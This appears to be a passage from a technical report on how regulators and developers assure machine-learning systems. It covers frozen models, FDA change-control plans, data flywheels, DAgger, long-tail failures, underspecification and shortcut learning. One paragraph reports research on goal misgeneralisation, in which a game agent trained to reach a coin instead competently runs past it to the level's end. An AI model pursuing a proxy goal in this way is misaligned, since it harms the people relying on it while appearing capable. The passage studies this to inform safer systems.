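Earlier work by EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software, is more specific about what a guarantee depends on. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) repeat two assumptions behind the statistical guarantee for a frozen model: developers carefully control reuse of the test set, and inputs in use fit the distribution they planned for. They also consider it fundamental that performance guarantees still hold when the model is moved to the aircraft's hardware. Otherwise the guarantees would not apply to the model used in flight.

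The FAA began with individual projects. It distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed in use, from "learning" systems, which keep changing, and its first approvals will cover only learned systems. In one project, Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to suggest efficient cruising altitudes in place of a slower conventional calculation. The function is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion. Collins described the network, its operating domain, its training data and its test results, and the FAA agreed on a way to show that such a network complies with existing rules.

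According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft standard concentrates on how developers build a model and gives too little attention to the finished product. The agency would like applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the deployed model, including its expected error, sensitivity to changes in the input and how completely the data cover the valid inputs. Applicants can measure most of these properties in any frozen model, however it was trained.

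EASA's scope already extends beyond supervised learning. In November 2025 the agency proposed detailed specifications, NPA 2025-07, as part of its response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace reports that they cover supervised learning and unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data, and that EASA plans to extend them to reinforcement learning and generative AI. In June 2026 the agency released a proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which includes reinforcement learning and operations with no human user present (EASA, 2026). The consultation ran until 12 August, and neither proposal is binding law.

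### How the FDA allows for retraining

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses or treats patients. In a 2019 discussion paper, it defined a "locked" algorithm as one that gives the same result each time for the same input and does not change with use. It noted that the machine-learning devices it had allowed on the market by then typically used locked algorithms.

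Locking creates a problem for makers who keep collecting useful data. If a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, the maker normally has to apply to the FDA again. In December 2022 Congress authorized the agency to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The maker can then make the planned changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

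The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. It recommends that a plan contain three parts:

1. **A description of the modifications.** The maker lists the specific changes it intends to make, says whether people or software will carry them out, and says whether every device will receive the same update.
2. **A modification protocol.** The maker explains how it will collect new data and establish the right answers, how it will retrain the model, which tests the new version must pass, and how it will install the update and inform users.
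3. **An impact assessment.** The maker compares the device with and without each change, weighs the benefits and risks, and considers how the changes might affect one another.

Suppose a company sells software that marks possible tumours on lung scans, and it wants the software to work with a new scanner. Its plan could specify retraining on 2,000 labelled scans from that scanner and require the new version to find at least 90% of tumours in separate test scans from each scanner, old and new. If the new version finds 93% on the new scanner but only 87% on the old one, the company cannot release it under the plan. The company also could not use the plan to make the software mark broken ribs, because that would be a different use of the device.

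Under this arrangement, the FDA and the maker agree in advance to limit how an update may change measured performance, but a scan may still get a different result after the update. Aviation can work in a similar way. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report, describes developers collecting data while a static model is in service, then replacing it with another static model.

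### What labels, freezing and a bounded domain each contribute

The first aviation rules require labelled training data, a frozen model and a stated operating domain together, so people can easily credit one requirement with the benefits of another. Agogino and colleagues define the three separately, and a system can have any one without the others.

| System | Labels in training | Frozen in use | Same output for the same input | Error rate known before release |
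|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat flap as sold | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for cases like those in the test |
| Cat flap that retrains each night on its owner's corrections | Yes | No | Only until the next retraining | Only for the first version |
| Air traffic adviser that developers train with rewards and then freeze | No | Yes | Yes, if it always picks its top-rated option | Yes, for traffic like that in the test |

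The second cat flap uses supervised learning throughout, but the maker tested a model that the owner uses for only one night. Training on labelled data therefore provides neither repeatability nor a lasting error rate.

The air traffic adviser resembles a case in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*. The system learns from rewards over many thousands of training episodes, and its policy, the rule that turns a traffic situation into a recommended instruction, is frozen during the trial. A human controller decides whether to pass the instruction to the pilot. Testers could run this policy on independent samples of simulated traffic and count the hours in which two aircraft come too close together. If each hour of traffic is treated as one test case, the same error bounds would apply as for an image classifier.

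Testing the policy is still harder than testing a classifier. During the trial, its inputs come from live radar and flight plans instead of a simulator. Its instructions also affect where the aircraft go next, so recordings of past traffic cannot show what would have happened if controllers had followed those instructions. The tester of a cat flap, by contrast, can reuse the same photographs for every new model. Training on labelled data does not remove this difficulty, because the outputs of a supervised model that steers an aircraft towards a runway determine what its camera records a second later. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts an existing assurance method to such feedback loops and to training with rewards, in six stages from defining the safety requirements to deployment.

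A bounded domain defines which cases an error rate is meant to cover, but the rate also depends on how often each condition occurs within it. Suppose a landing system is approved for clear weather and fog, and misjudges 1% of clear approaches and 10% of foggy ones. Its overall error rate is 1.9% if a tenth of the approaches are in fog and 5.5% if half are. This is why EASA asks for the distribution of each operating parameter as well as its range.

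The domain also helps with known failures, but only in conditions already found to be difficult. Developers can exclude fog if tests show that the system does badly in it, but they still cannot say which approaches in clear weather will be in the 1%. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the opening chapters of EASA's proposed Issue 03, describes the domain as a substitute for tracing each output to a requirement. An engineer can confirm that an output occurred within the declared conditions, which is much weaker than knowing that it was correct.

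Regulators could reply that labels matter because they supply a right answer to test against. The FAA wants applicants to measure, among other properties, how closely a model's output agrees with the expected output in the data, which the labels provide. With labels, an assessor can count errors separately for each runway or type of aircraft and ask experts to check the doubtful ones. A low reward after an hour of simulated traffic shows that something went badly, but not which instruction was wrong or what the controller should have said instead.

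This is a strong argument for labelled test cases but a weaker one for labelled training, because testers can use the same cases to check a model trained another way. Labels are also a poor way to test some tasks. A controller can often keep two aircraft apart by turning either one or changing its altitude, so a label that names a single correct instruction would count good alternatives as errors. Checking the distance between the aircraft would be more useful.

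Another advantage of supervised training is that developers train and test against the same kind of answer. A reward can differ from what they want in ways they did not foresee. For example, a system rewarded for avoiding conflicts between aircraft might learn to keep them waiting on the ground. Labels reduce this problem but do not eliminate it, because a detector that misses an approaching aircraft can have the same loss as one that reports an aircraft in an empty sky, although the first mistake is far more dangerous.

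## The case that failures are gaps in the data and can be labelled away

Companies that run thousands of copies of a learned system keep encountering situations that were missing from the data collected before release. Many of their engineers take a surprising failure as evidence that the training data lacked some kind of example. On this view, developers can fill the gap by labelling examples of that kind, and the system becomes more predictable as they fill more gaps.

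Andrej Karpathy, who led the team that trained the neural networks for Tesla's Autopilot, is probably the best-known advocate of this view. In an interview quoted in codecompass00's *How Tesla Continuously and Automatically Improves Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability*, he said that networks struggle in rare situations because "they weren't told what to do in those rare cases". He proposed collecting large numbers of such cases and feeding them back into training.

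The computer scientist Andrew Ng has promoted a similar approach called "data-centric AI", which *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes as giving priority to curating the dataset over developing the model. Ng's letter *Why AI Projects Fail, Part 3* describes two failures that fit this approach well. A speech recogniser trained mainly on adult voices got worse as its users became younger, and a factory inspection system trained on one month of images got worse when the lighting changed. In both cases the missing data is easy to identify. But Ng is less confident about predicting such failures, and writes that performance on brand-new data "seems to involve a huge component of luck".

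### The data loop

Karpathy called Tesla's procedure a "data engine", and other companies call theirs a "data flywheel". "You spin this data engine loop over and over," he said in 2019, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Andrej Karpathy Talks Neural Networks & Tesla Autopilot* (2019). The details differ between companies, but the loop has roughly six steps:

1. **Detect failures.** Tesla ran new models in "ghost mode", where a model makes predictions without controlling the car, and engineers looked for wrong ones. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, uses a separate model called the Critic to flag poor driving, along with feedback from riders.
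2. **Search for similar cases.** One failure is rarely enough to train on. When Tesla wanted to recognise partly hidden stop signs, its engineers trained a detector for them on existing images and sent it to customers' cars. According to *Tracking the Elusive Stop Sign*, the cars sent back tens of thousands of new examples.
3. **Label them.** People can do this, with help from networks that are too large and slow to run in a car. When the failure is a bad manoeuvre, the label is a better one.
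4. **Retrain.** Developers add the new examples to the old ones and train again.
5. **Test.** Tesla turned wrong predictions into tests for later versions. Waymo runs the new version in a simulator, where the Critic checks whether the correction worked.
6. **Release the new version** and start again.

According to the newsletter Dynamically Typed, Tesla's engineers had written 221 triggers by 2021 that selected which scenes cars sent back. The electric-car maker Rivian similarly uses a recorder that uploads only "important, interesting events", according to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026). Such filters reduce labelling work, but engineers have to decide beforehand what counts as interesting.

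Detecting failures is the step most likely to limit the loop. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned robots, finds that flywheels have worked best where success is easy to detect. A robot can sense whether it is holding an object, so it can label its own grasp attempts. But when a car passes a cyclist too closely, there may be no crash or complaint to flag the failure. Waymo's Critic is meant to catch such cases, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns that without a strong Critic the driving model risks "grading its own homework". However, Waymo builds the Critic and the driving model from the same underlying model, so both may miss the same things.

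Current loops also go beyond supervised learning. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an outer loop that turns flagged events into training examples and an inner loop that uses reinforcement learning in simulation. The company's driving record therefore can't show how much the corrected examples contributed.

### Choosing what to label

Active learning is a family of methods for choosing which unlabelled cases people should label. Often developers run the model on all the cases and have people label the ones where its confidence is lowest. The maker of the cat flap, with 10,000 new photographs and money for 500 labels, could pick the 500 for which the model's probability of "cat" is closest to 50%. Another method is to train several models and pick the cases on which they disagree. Choosing cases by low confidence tends to miss confident mistakes, though,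 such as a fox that the model rates 99% cat. The chosen cases also include too many hard ones to represent normal use, so developers still need a random sample to estimate the error rate.

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, used measured failures instead of confidence to choose the mix of new training scenes. They reconstructed real streets in simulation and added a pedestrian who steps out from behind a vehicle. They sorted the scenes into four groups by how soon the car would hit the pedestrian, and gave each group a share of the next round's training scenes in proportion to its failure rate. For example, if the four groups fail 60%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time, a round of 400 new scenes would include 200, 100, 67 and 33 from each group, respectively.

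After five rounds, one driving model avoided a collision in 76.5% of the held-out scenes, up from 39%. With the same amount of training, the method's collision rate was 10.1% lower than that of the best alternative the researchers tried. The method can direct effort towards the hardest versions of an event, but engineers first had to think of the event itself, in this case a hidden pedestrian.

### Compounding errors and DAgger

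Imitation learning, in which a model learns to act by copying an expert, provides a theoretical argument for the loop. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the inputs are situations the expert met and the labels are the expert's actions. As in air traffic control, the model's own actions affect which situations it meets next. A careful driver stays in the middle of the lane, so recordings of that driver contain few examples of steering back from the edge. If the model drifts towards the edge, it has little training data for that position and is more likely to make another mistake.

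Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage. A task has $T$ steps, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. In situations that the expert meets, the model disagrees with the expert with probability $\varepsilon$. If $J$ is the expected total cost, then

$$J(\text{model}) \le J(\text{expert}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

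One factor of $T$ is there because the model can make its first mistake at any of $T$ steps, and the other because that mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps.

If a car makes 100 steering decisions, each with a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and each wrong decision puts it outside the lane for one step, it will spend an average of 0.1 steps outside the lane. If the car instead leaves the lane at its first wrong decision and never returns, the probability that it is outside at step $t$ is $1 - 0.999^t$. Adding this up over 100 steps gives an average of 4.9 steps outside the lane. Over 200 steps the average is 18.8, so doubling the length of the drive nearly quadruples the number of steps outside the lane.

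Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", to prevent this. The expert first demonstrates the task, and developers train a model on the demonstrations. They then let the model act and record the situations it gets into. The expert labels each situation with the action they would have taken, and the developers retrain on all the examples collected so far. They repeat the cycle and keep the version that does best on validation data. For such a model the bound becomes

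$$J(\text{model}) \le J(\text{expert}) + uT\varepsilon$$

plus a small constant. Here $\varepsilon$ is an error rate in situations that the models reach themselves. The quantity $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert needs five steps to return to the lane, $u$ is 5. With the same 0.1% error rate, the extra cost is at most about 0.5 over 100 steps and 1 over 200, so it grows in proportion to $T$.

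The guarantee holds only if the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to $uT$ and the model can reproduce the expert's answers in the situations collected. It must also be possible to recover from mistakes. If one wrong turn takes the car over a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic in $T$ again.

In an experiment with a racing game, training on more laps by a human expert did not make the model fall off the track less often, because the laps were all very similar. With DAgger, the model almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15. A model trained on expert play of *Super Mario Bros.* often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger helped much less in a handwriting task, where the model's output affected only a small part of its next input, the previous letter. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%.

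These results make the engineers' view more specific. The missing examples are often situations the model itself causes, so adding more examples of good performance may not supply them.

Researchers have since disputed how often compounding is a problem. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that behaviour cloning can also achieve a cost that grows only in proportion to $T$. The result requires training with cross-entropy loss, an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, a single rule for all steps, and a family of models that includes the expert's rule. Under these conditions, asking the expert for labels during the model's own attempts brings no general improvement, although the researchers expect it to help in practice.

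The theory is less favourable for continuous actions, such as setting a steering angle, which robots and cars often have to take. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems that look easy to control. Behaviour cloning avoids this if the expert's demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) therefore proposes exploring on purpose while collecting demonstrations, and also proposes having the model predict several actions at once.

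*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) found that models which decided at every step, using older observations, did about as well as those using the second method. The smaller number of separate decisions therefore doesn't seem to explain why that method works.

### The long tail

Rare events are the hardest test for the data loop. A car that fails in a thousand kinds of event, each of which occurs once in a million miles, would fail every thousand miles on average. If developers permanently fixed a hundred kinds, they would remove a tenth of the failures, and the car would still fail every 1,111 miles. To reach one failure in 10,000 miles, they would have to fix 900 kinds.

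This is easier with a larger fleet. In 100,000 miles, a small test fleet would encounter only about 95 of the thousand kinds. In five million miles, a fleet would encounter all but about seven. Waymo's cars drive millions of miles a week and, according to the company, encounter "one in a million" events weekly. For a tail of this shape, a large company can make the loop work if it notices the failures and each correction lasts.

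A real tail may also include much rarer events. If there were 100,000 more kinds, each occurring once in 100 million miles, together they would also cause one failure every thousand miles, but the fleet would meet fewer than 5% of them in five million miles. Fixing all of the original thousand kinds would then only halve the overall failure rate.

In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Karpathy called progress in self-driving a "march of nines", in which each further nine of reliability, such as the step from 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same amount of work. But each nine also makes failures ten times rarer, so the same fleet has to drive ten times as far to find as many. Waymo accepts that it can't find every edge case on the road and uses simulation to look for some of them in advance.

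### The cost of finding new kinds of failure

Nobody knows how many kinds of failure a real system has. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, a preprint about language models, estimate how the cost of finding new ones grows. They assume that the number of kinds discovered after $N$ observed failures is at most

$$A + \sigma \ln N$$

where $A$ and $\sigma$ are constants for a given area of use. One of their sources is ErrorAtlas, a catalogue that sorts at least 10,000 failures of 83 models into 17 categories. With $A = 0$, this gives $\sigma = 17/\ln(10{,}000)$, or about 1.85. If discovery follows this curve, finding five more kinds takes $e^{5/1.85}$, or about 15, times as many failures. Finding ten more takes about 220 times as many, which would mean 2.2 million failures instead of 10,000.

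The evidence for these multipliers is weak. The formula is an upper limit, so they hold only if the number of kinds discovered stays close to it. A single count also can't determine the shape of a curve. Arbuzov and colleagues discuss an alternative in which the number of kinds grows as a power of $N$, as the number of different words does in a growing collection of text. A power of about 0.31 fits the same 17 categories. On that curve, finding five more kinds takes only 2.3 times as many failures, and finding ten more takes about 4.5 times as many. They acknowledge that nobody has published the measurements needed to decide between the two curves.

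The result also depends on what counts as a kind of failure. In one set of programming tests that the paper cites, two error types account for 86% of failures. The more common is "AssertionError", which in such tests usually means that the program ran but gave a wrong answer. Programs give wrong answers for many unrelated reasons, so a developer can't expect one batch of labelled examples to fix them all.

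Even so, most failures may belong to a few common kinds, which developers find early. Under the paper's formula for a catalogue of 17 kinds, fixing the 5 most common is enough to halve the error rate in difficult decisions, but a 90% reduction requires fixing 13. Many of the fixes the paper lists are tools, such as a calculator program or a filter that blocks badly formed output, so this evidence supports cataloguing failures more than it supports labelling them away.

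### Limiting the domain to cap the tail

If new kinds of failure never stop appearing, no finite list of fixes can cover them all. Arbuzov and colleagues reply that developers don't need to cover every possible use. A company can set the tasks, users, information sources and standards for a good answer for a given period, for example by offering only contract review in one jurisdiction. They expect the failures within such limits to form a finite list, or one that stops growing for practical purposes. They present this as an assumption, and limiting the tasks does not by itself prove it.

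For cars, the equivalent is a narrow operating domain. If 600 of the thousand kinds of event occur only in snow or on motorways, keeping the cars away from both reduces failures from one in 1,000 miles to one in 2,500, as long as the other kinds don't become more frequent. This needs no new labels, but the company has to recognise snow reliably and give up business in snow and on motorways. It can then use the data loop on the remaining 400 kinds.

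The cap lasts only while conditions inside the domain stay the same. New vehicles and road layouts can appear on streets where the cars are already allowed to drive. A change in lighting made Ng's factory inspection system perform worse, even though its job and location were the same.

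## The case that labels leave the learned rule undetermined

Developers who use the data loop treat a surprising failure as a sign that some kind of example was missing. Critics reply that even a large set of correct labels rarely singles out one rule for turning inputs into outputs. If so, developers can have a low training loss and a good test score without knowing which rule the model has learned.

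The argument has three steps:

1. Many different rules fit the same labelled examples.
2. Training returns one of these rules, and choices that have nothing to do with the task, such as the random starting values of the parameters, can affect which one.
3. A held-out test set from the same source can't tell the rules apart if they differ only on inputs that the source rarely produces.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this state underspecification. The third step follows from arithmetic. If two rules disagree on a share $\delta$ of the cases from a source, their error rates on that source differ by at most $\delta$. If two rules for the cat flap disagree only about foxes, and one photograph in 10,000 shows a fox, their error rates differ by at most 0.01 percentage points. A test set of 10,000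 photographs has a 37% chance of containing no fox at all. In a garden where one visitor in five is a fox, the error rates of the same two rules differ by 20 percentage points.

This argument is compatible with the statistical guarantee for a frozen model, because the guarantee covers only cases from the tested source and the dispute is about behaviour beyond the sample.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) gives a clear example. Its models learned to classify sequences of brackets, and could do so by checking either that the brackets nest properly or that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. Training on 200,000 different sequences did not determine which rule a model learned. The sequence "())(" satisfies only the second rule. On a test set made up entirely of such sequences, a model that had learned nesting scored 100% and one that had learned counting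 scored 0%.

Underspecification also occurs in models with only two parameters. D'Amour and colleagues use a standard model of an epidemic, in which $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early data can determine only this difference. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ both give growth of 0.2 a day, but 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and 4.5% in the second. The forecast depends on the value of $D$ from which the fitting procedure started.

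### When the worse rule gets the better score

Sometimes the wrong rule scores higher on the test set. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives an example built from the MNIST handwritten digits. The task is to say whether a digit is low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). The researchers reversed a random quarter of the labels, so a rule based on the digit's shape can be right only 75% of the time. They then coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label for 80% of the digits in one training set and 90% in another, but only 10% in the set that represented actual use.

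If the two training sets are the same size, the rules perform as follows:

| Rule | Accuracy on held-out cases from the training sources | Accuracy in use |
|---|---|---|
| Go by colour | 85% | 10% |
| Go by shape | 75% | 75% |

A developer who chose between the colour and shape rules by test score would pick colour. Ordinary training also produced a network that relied mostly on colour. It was right on 87.4% of the training cases but only 17.1% of the cases in use. A network given the digits in grey scored about 73% on both.

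The training data did contain a hint that colour was unreliable, because colour matched the label more closely in one set than in the other. Developers usually pool and shuffle their data, which removes the hint. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a training method that uses such differences to look for more stable features.

D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure and distinguish it from underspecification, where the competing rules score equally well. Retraining can help tell the two apart, because models from the same procedure can fail in different ways when a task is underspecified. Arjovsky and colleagues trained their network ten times, and accuracy in use had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points, so every run had the same defect.

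### Models that differ only in their random seed

A random seed is a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples. D'Amour and colleagues trained groups of models that differed only or mainly in their seeds. They checked that the models in each group scored about the same on an ordinary test set, then ran stress tests, each a set of inputs designed to probe a particular property.

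| Task and number of models | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects, 50 models | 75.9% right, standard deviation 0.1 points | Heavily pixelated images: 19.7% right, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| Recognising objects after pretraining on about 300 million images, 30 models | 86.2% right, standard deviation 0.1 points | Images with altered contrast: 46.2% right, standard deviation 1.9 points |
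| Working out whom a pronoun refers to, 100 models | 96.0% to 96.5% right | Correlation between the model's gender associations and the share of women in each occupation: 0.26 to 0.51 |
| Rating how similar two sentences are, 100 models | Correlation with human ratings: 0.87 to 0.90 | The same correlation with occupations: 0.3 to 0.7 |

Ordinary test scores were little or no help in predicting which models would do best on the stress tests. In the pronoun task, for instance, some models relied on occupational stereotypes about twice as strongly as others with nearly the same accuracy.

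The medical results were more mixed. Ten models for detecting eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the ordinary test set. Ten models for skin conditions also varied across skin types, but chance differences between small samples could explain the spread for three of the four types analysed.

The researchers tested 15 models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. They shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. The models' scores fell and varied more, which suggests the models had relied on hospital routine to different degrees. In two models that differed only in their random seed, most of the changed decisions also came at different points in the patients' records.

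Changing the seed reveals only some of the rules that fit the data, so these spreads probably understate how many there are. The differences between seeds also explain only part of the failure. All 50 object recognisers did badly on pixelated images, and picking the best one would have improved the score by only a few points.

A stress-test result for one trained model may therefore not hold for another trained in the same way. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) calculates that, in medical imaging, variation between such models increases the evidence needed to claim that one model is better than another.

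### Why gradient descent takes shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos and colleagues describe a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners, so the network learned the positions instead of the shapes.

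In the coloured digits example, colour had an advantage because the labels were noisy. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, show that gradient descent can adopt a shortcut even when the proper feature is always right and just as easy to use. They identify two causes, which they call statistical skew and geometric skew.

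Statistical skew arises early in training. Suppose a model separates cows from camels with the score

$$w_{\text{shape}}\,x_{\text{shape}} + w_{\text{ground}}\,x_{\text{ground}}$$

A cow's shape counts as +1 and a camel's as −1, while grass counts as +1 and sand as −1. The score is the weighted sum of the two features, and a positive score means "cow". Shape always matches the label, while 90% of cows stand on grass and 90% of camels on sand. If both weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent raises each weight in proportion to how well its feature agrees with the label, which is 1 for shape and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the ground. With a step size of 0.1 and the exponential loss that the paper analyses, the weights become 0.1 and 0.08. A clearly visible cow on sand still gets a positive score of 0.02. If the cow is half hidden and its shape counts as only 0.5, the score is 0.05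 − 0.08 = −0.03, and the model classifies it as a camel.

More training reduces this reliance on the ground, but very slowly. As the model classifies the examples more confidently, the loss flattens and the steps get smaller. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the shortcut's influence relative to the proper feature's shrinks in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time. At that rate, the shortcut has half as much relative influence after about a million steps as it has after 1,000.

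To check this in neural networks, they made a dataset in which the shortcut agreed with the label for half the images. They then duplicated the images where it agreed until these outnumbered the others ten to one. The duplicates added no new information, yet networks trained on the enlarged dataset relied more on the shortcut than those trained on the original.

Geometric skew affects the rule that training approaches if it continues indefinitely. For linear models, gradient descent tends towards the rule that separates all the examples by a fixed margin with the smallest possible weights. In the image collections the researchers examined, separating more examples by shape required larger weights, perhaps because larger collections contain harder cases. The model can keep its weights smaller by using the ground to classify most animals and shape to classify the exceptions.

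Suppose the weights needed to separate the exceptions are only 4% as large as those needed to separate every animal by shape. The paper's theorem then implies that the weight on the ground is at least 0.6. Swapping grass for sand therefore moves the score by at least 1.2, which is enough to reverse a decision made with a margin of 1. The proofs cover only linear models, but similar effects appeared in the experiments with networks.

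### Hospital identity and misplaced coins

Shortcuts can also come from differences in how institutions collect data. Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a network on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but 1.2% of the NIH images. A network could also identify which institution an image came from with more than 99.9% accuracy.

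The researchers measured performance by the probability that the network ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without examining the lungs, gives 0.861. The trained network scored 0.931 on held-out images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

The drop alone doesn't prove that the network used hospital identity, because Indiana's patients and equipment may have differed in other ways. But when the researchers made pneumonia much more common in the images from one training hospital, the network's score on images from the training hospitals rose with no matching improvement at Indiana. D'Amour and colleagues describe a similar case in which a skin cancer network relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions.

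Systems trained with rewards have the same problem, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often avoided the obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end of the level. Replacing labels with rewards therefore does not remove the ambiguity. An agent can learn to pursue the wrong goal competently, which may do more harm than failing clumsily.

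### Labels that record the wrong thing

In the examples of underspecification, the labels are correct but fit several rules. Labels can also clearly favour a rule that nobody wants. The simplest cause is labelling error. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. For the ImageNet validation set, one of the ten, the estimate was about 6%.

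Consistent labelling errors are harder to deal with than random ones because a model can learn them. Suppose the people who label photographs for the cat flap mistake one grey terrier for a cat, and 30 of 1,000 test photographs show this dog. A model that classifies every animal correctly scores 97%, while a model that has learned the labellers' mistake can score 100%.

Labellers sometimes disagree about the right answer. If 60% of labellers would call a blurred animal a cat and the dataset's maker uses the majority answer of three labellers, the label will be "cat" about 65% of the time. Two such panels would give different labels 46% of the time. Recording only the majority answer leaves this uncertainty out of both the training data and the test data.

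A proxy label is a measurement that developers use in place of a quantity that is hard to record. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) studied software that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. The software predicted future healthcare costs as a proxy for medical need. Because health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, it underestimated Black patients' needs. The paper calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A test set with cost labels could not have revealed the problem, since the software predicted costs well.

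### Shortcuts in larger models

Developers now usually start from a large pretrained model instead of training a new one on a single labelled dataset. Recent studies have found both underspecification and shortcuts in such models.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech recogniser with two billion parameters six times on 460 hours of audiobooks, using the same starting parameters and changing only the seed. The six versions' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobooks, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. The version that did best on audiobooks did worst on Common Voice.

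The study also compared error rates across groups of speakers. For Black speakers, the group with the most errors, the rates from the six versions spanned 4.68 points. The usual 95% interval, which testers calculate from a single version's results, was 1.76 points wide. That interval describes one frozen model and does not measure how much the next version might differ.

Language models can also learn shortcuts from the form of a sentence. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three sizes of the open language model OLMo-2 on facts about places, people, organisations and creative works. They gave each kind of fact its own sentence pattern, a fixed sequence of parts of speech. The models then completed 90% to 94% of the facts correctly in the familiar pattern, even when the researchers replaced key words with their opposites. When the same facts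 appeared in a pattern from another subject, accuracy fell to between 40% and 56%. The largest model (13 billion parameters) was no more resistant than the smallest (one billion).

The researchers created this link between pattern and subject, so the experiment doesn't show how often it occurs in ordinary training data. But on an existing test of whether messages are positive or negative, the accuracy of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model fell similarly, from 85% to 48%. They also report the effect in two larger models, GPT-4o and Llama-4 Maverick, although on the same measure Llama-4 Maverick's accuracy was 33% with both familiar and unfamiliar patterns.

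### How far varied data and pretraining help

Supporters of the data loop can reply that these are all gaps in the data. If a shortcut fails in some situation, labelled examples from that situation will count against it, and a broad enough collection should eliminate most bad rules.

The coloured digits example supports this reply. Suppose developers add a third training set of the same size, in which colour matches the label in only 10% of cases. Across all three sets, colour is right 60% of the time and shape 75%, so shape scores higher. However, colour still scores higher if the new examples make up less than about 13% of the total.

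Arjovsky and colleagues offer another reason for optimism. When people label images by looking at them, the right label for a given image tends to stay the same wherever the image comes from. Ordinary training therefore has a good chance of working if the data are varied enough. This reasoning is weaker when the label comes from something other than the image, such as a biopsy used to label an X-ray.

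Pretraining also reduces disagreement between models. D'Amour and colleagues tested pairs of object recognisers on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. Pairs without extra pretraining disagreed on 51% of the images, and pretrained pairs disagreed on 25%. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), a study of grammar, found that language models trained with three different seeds mostly agreed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between the highest and lowest of the three learning scores averaged 0.061, and it tended to be larger where the models had learned the grammar less well.

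Models can agree and still have learned the wrong rule, as the ten networks trained on coloured digits did. Pretraining can also introduce variation. When D'Amour and colleagues pretrained a language model repeatedly with different seeds, the resulting models relied on gender stereotypes to different degrees, and the differences persisted after fine-tuning.

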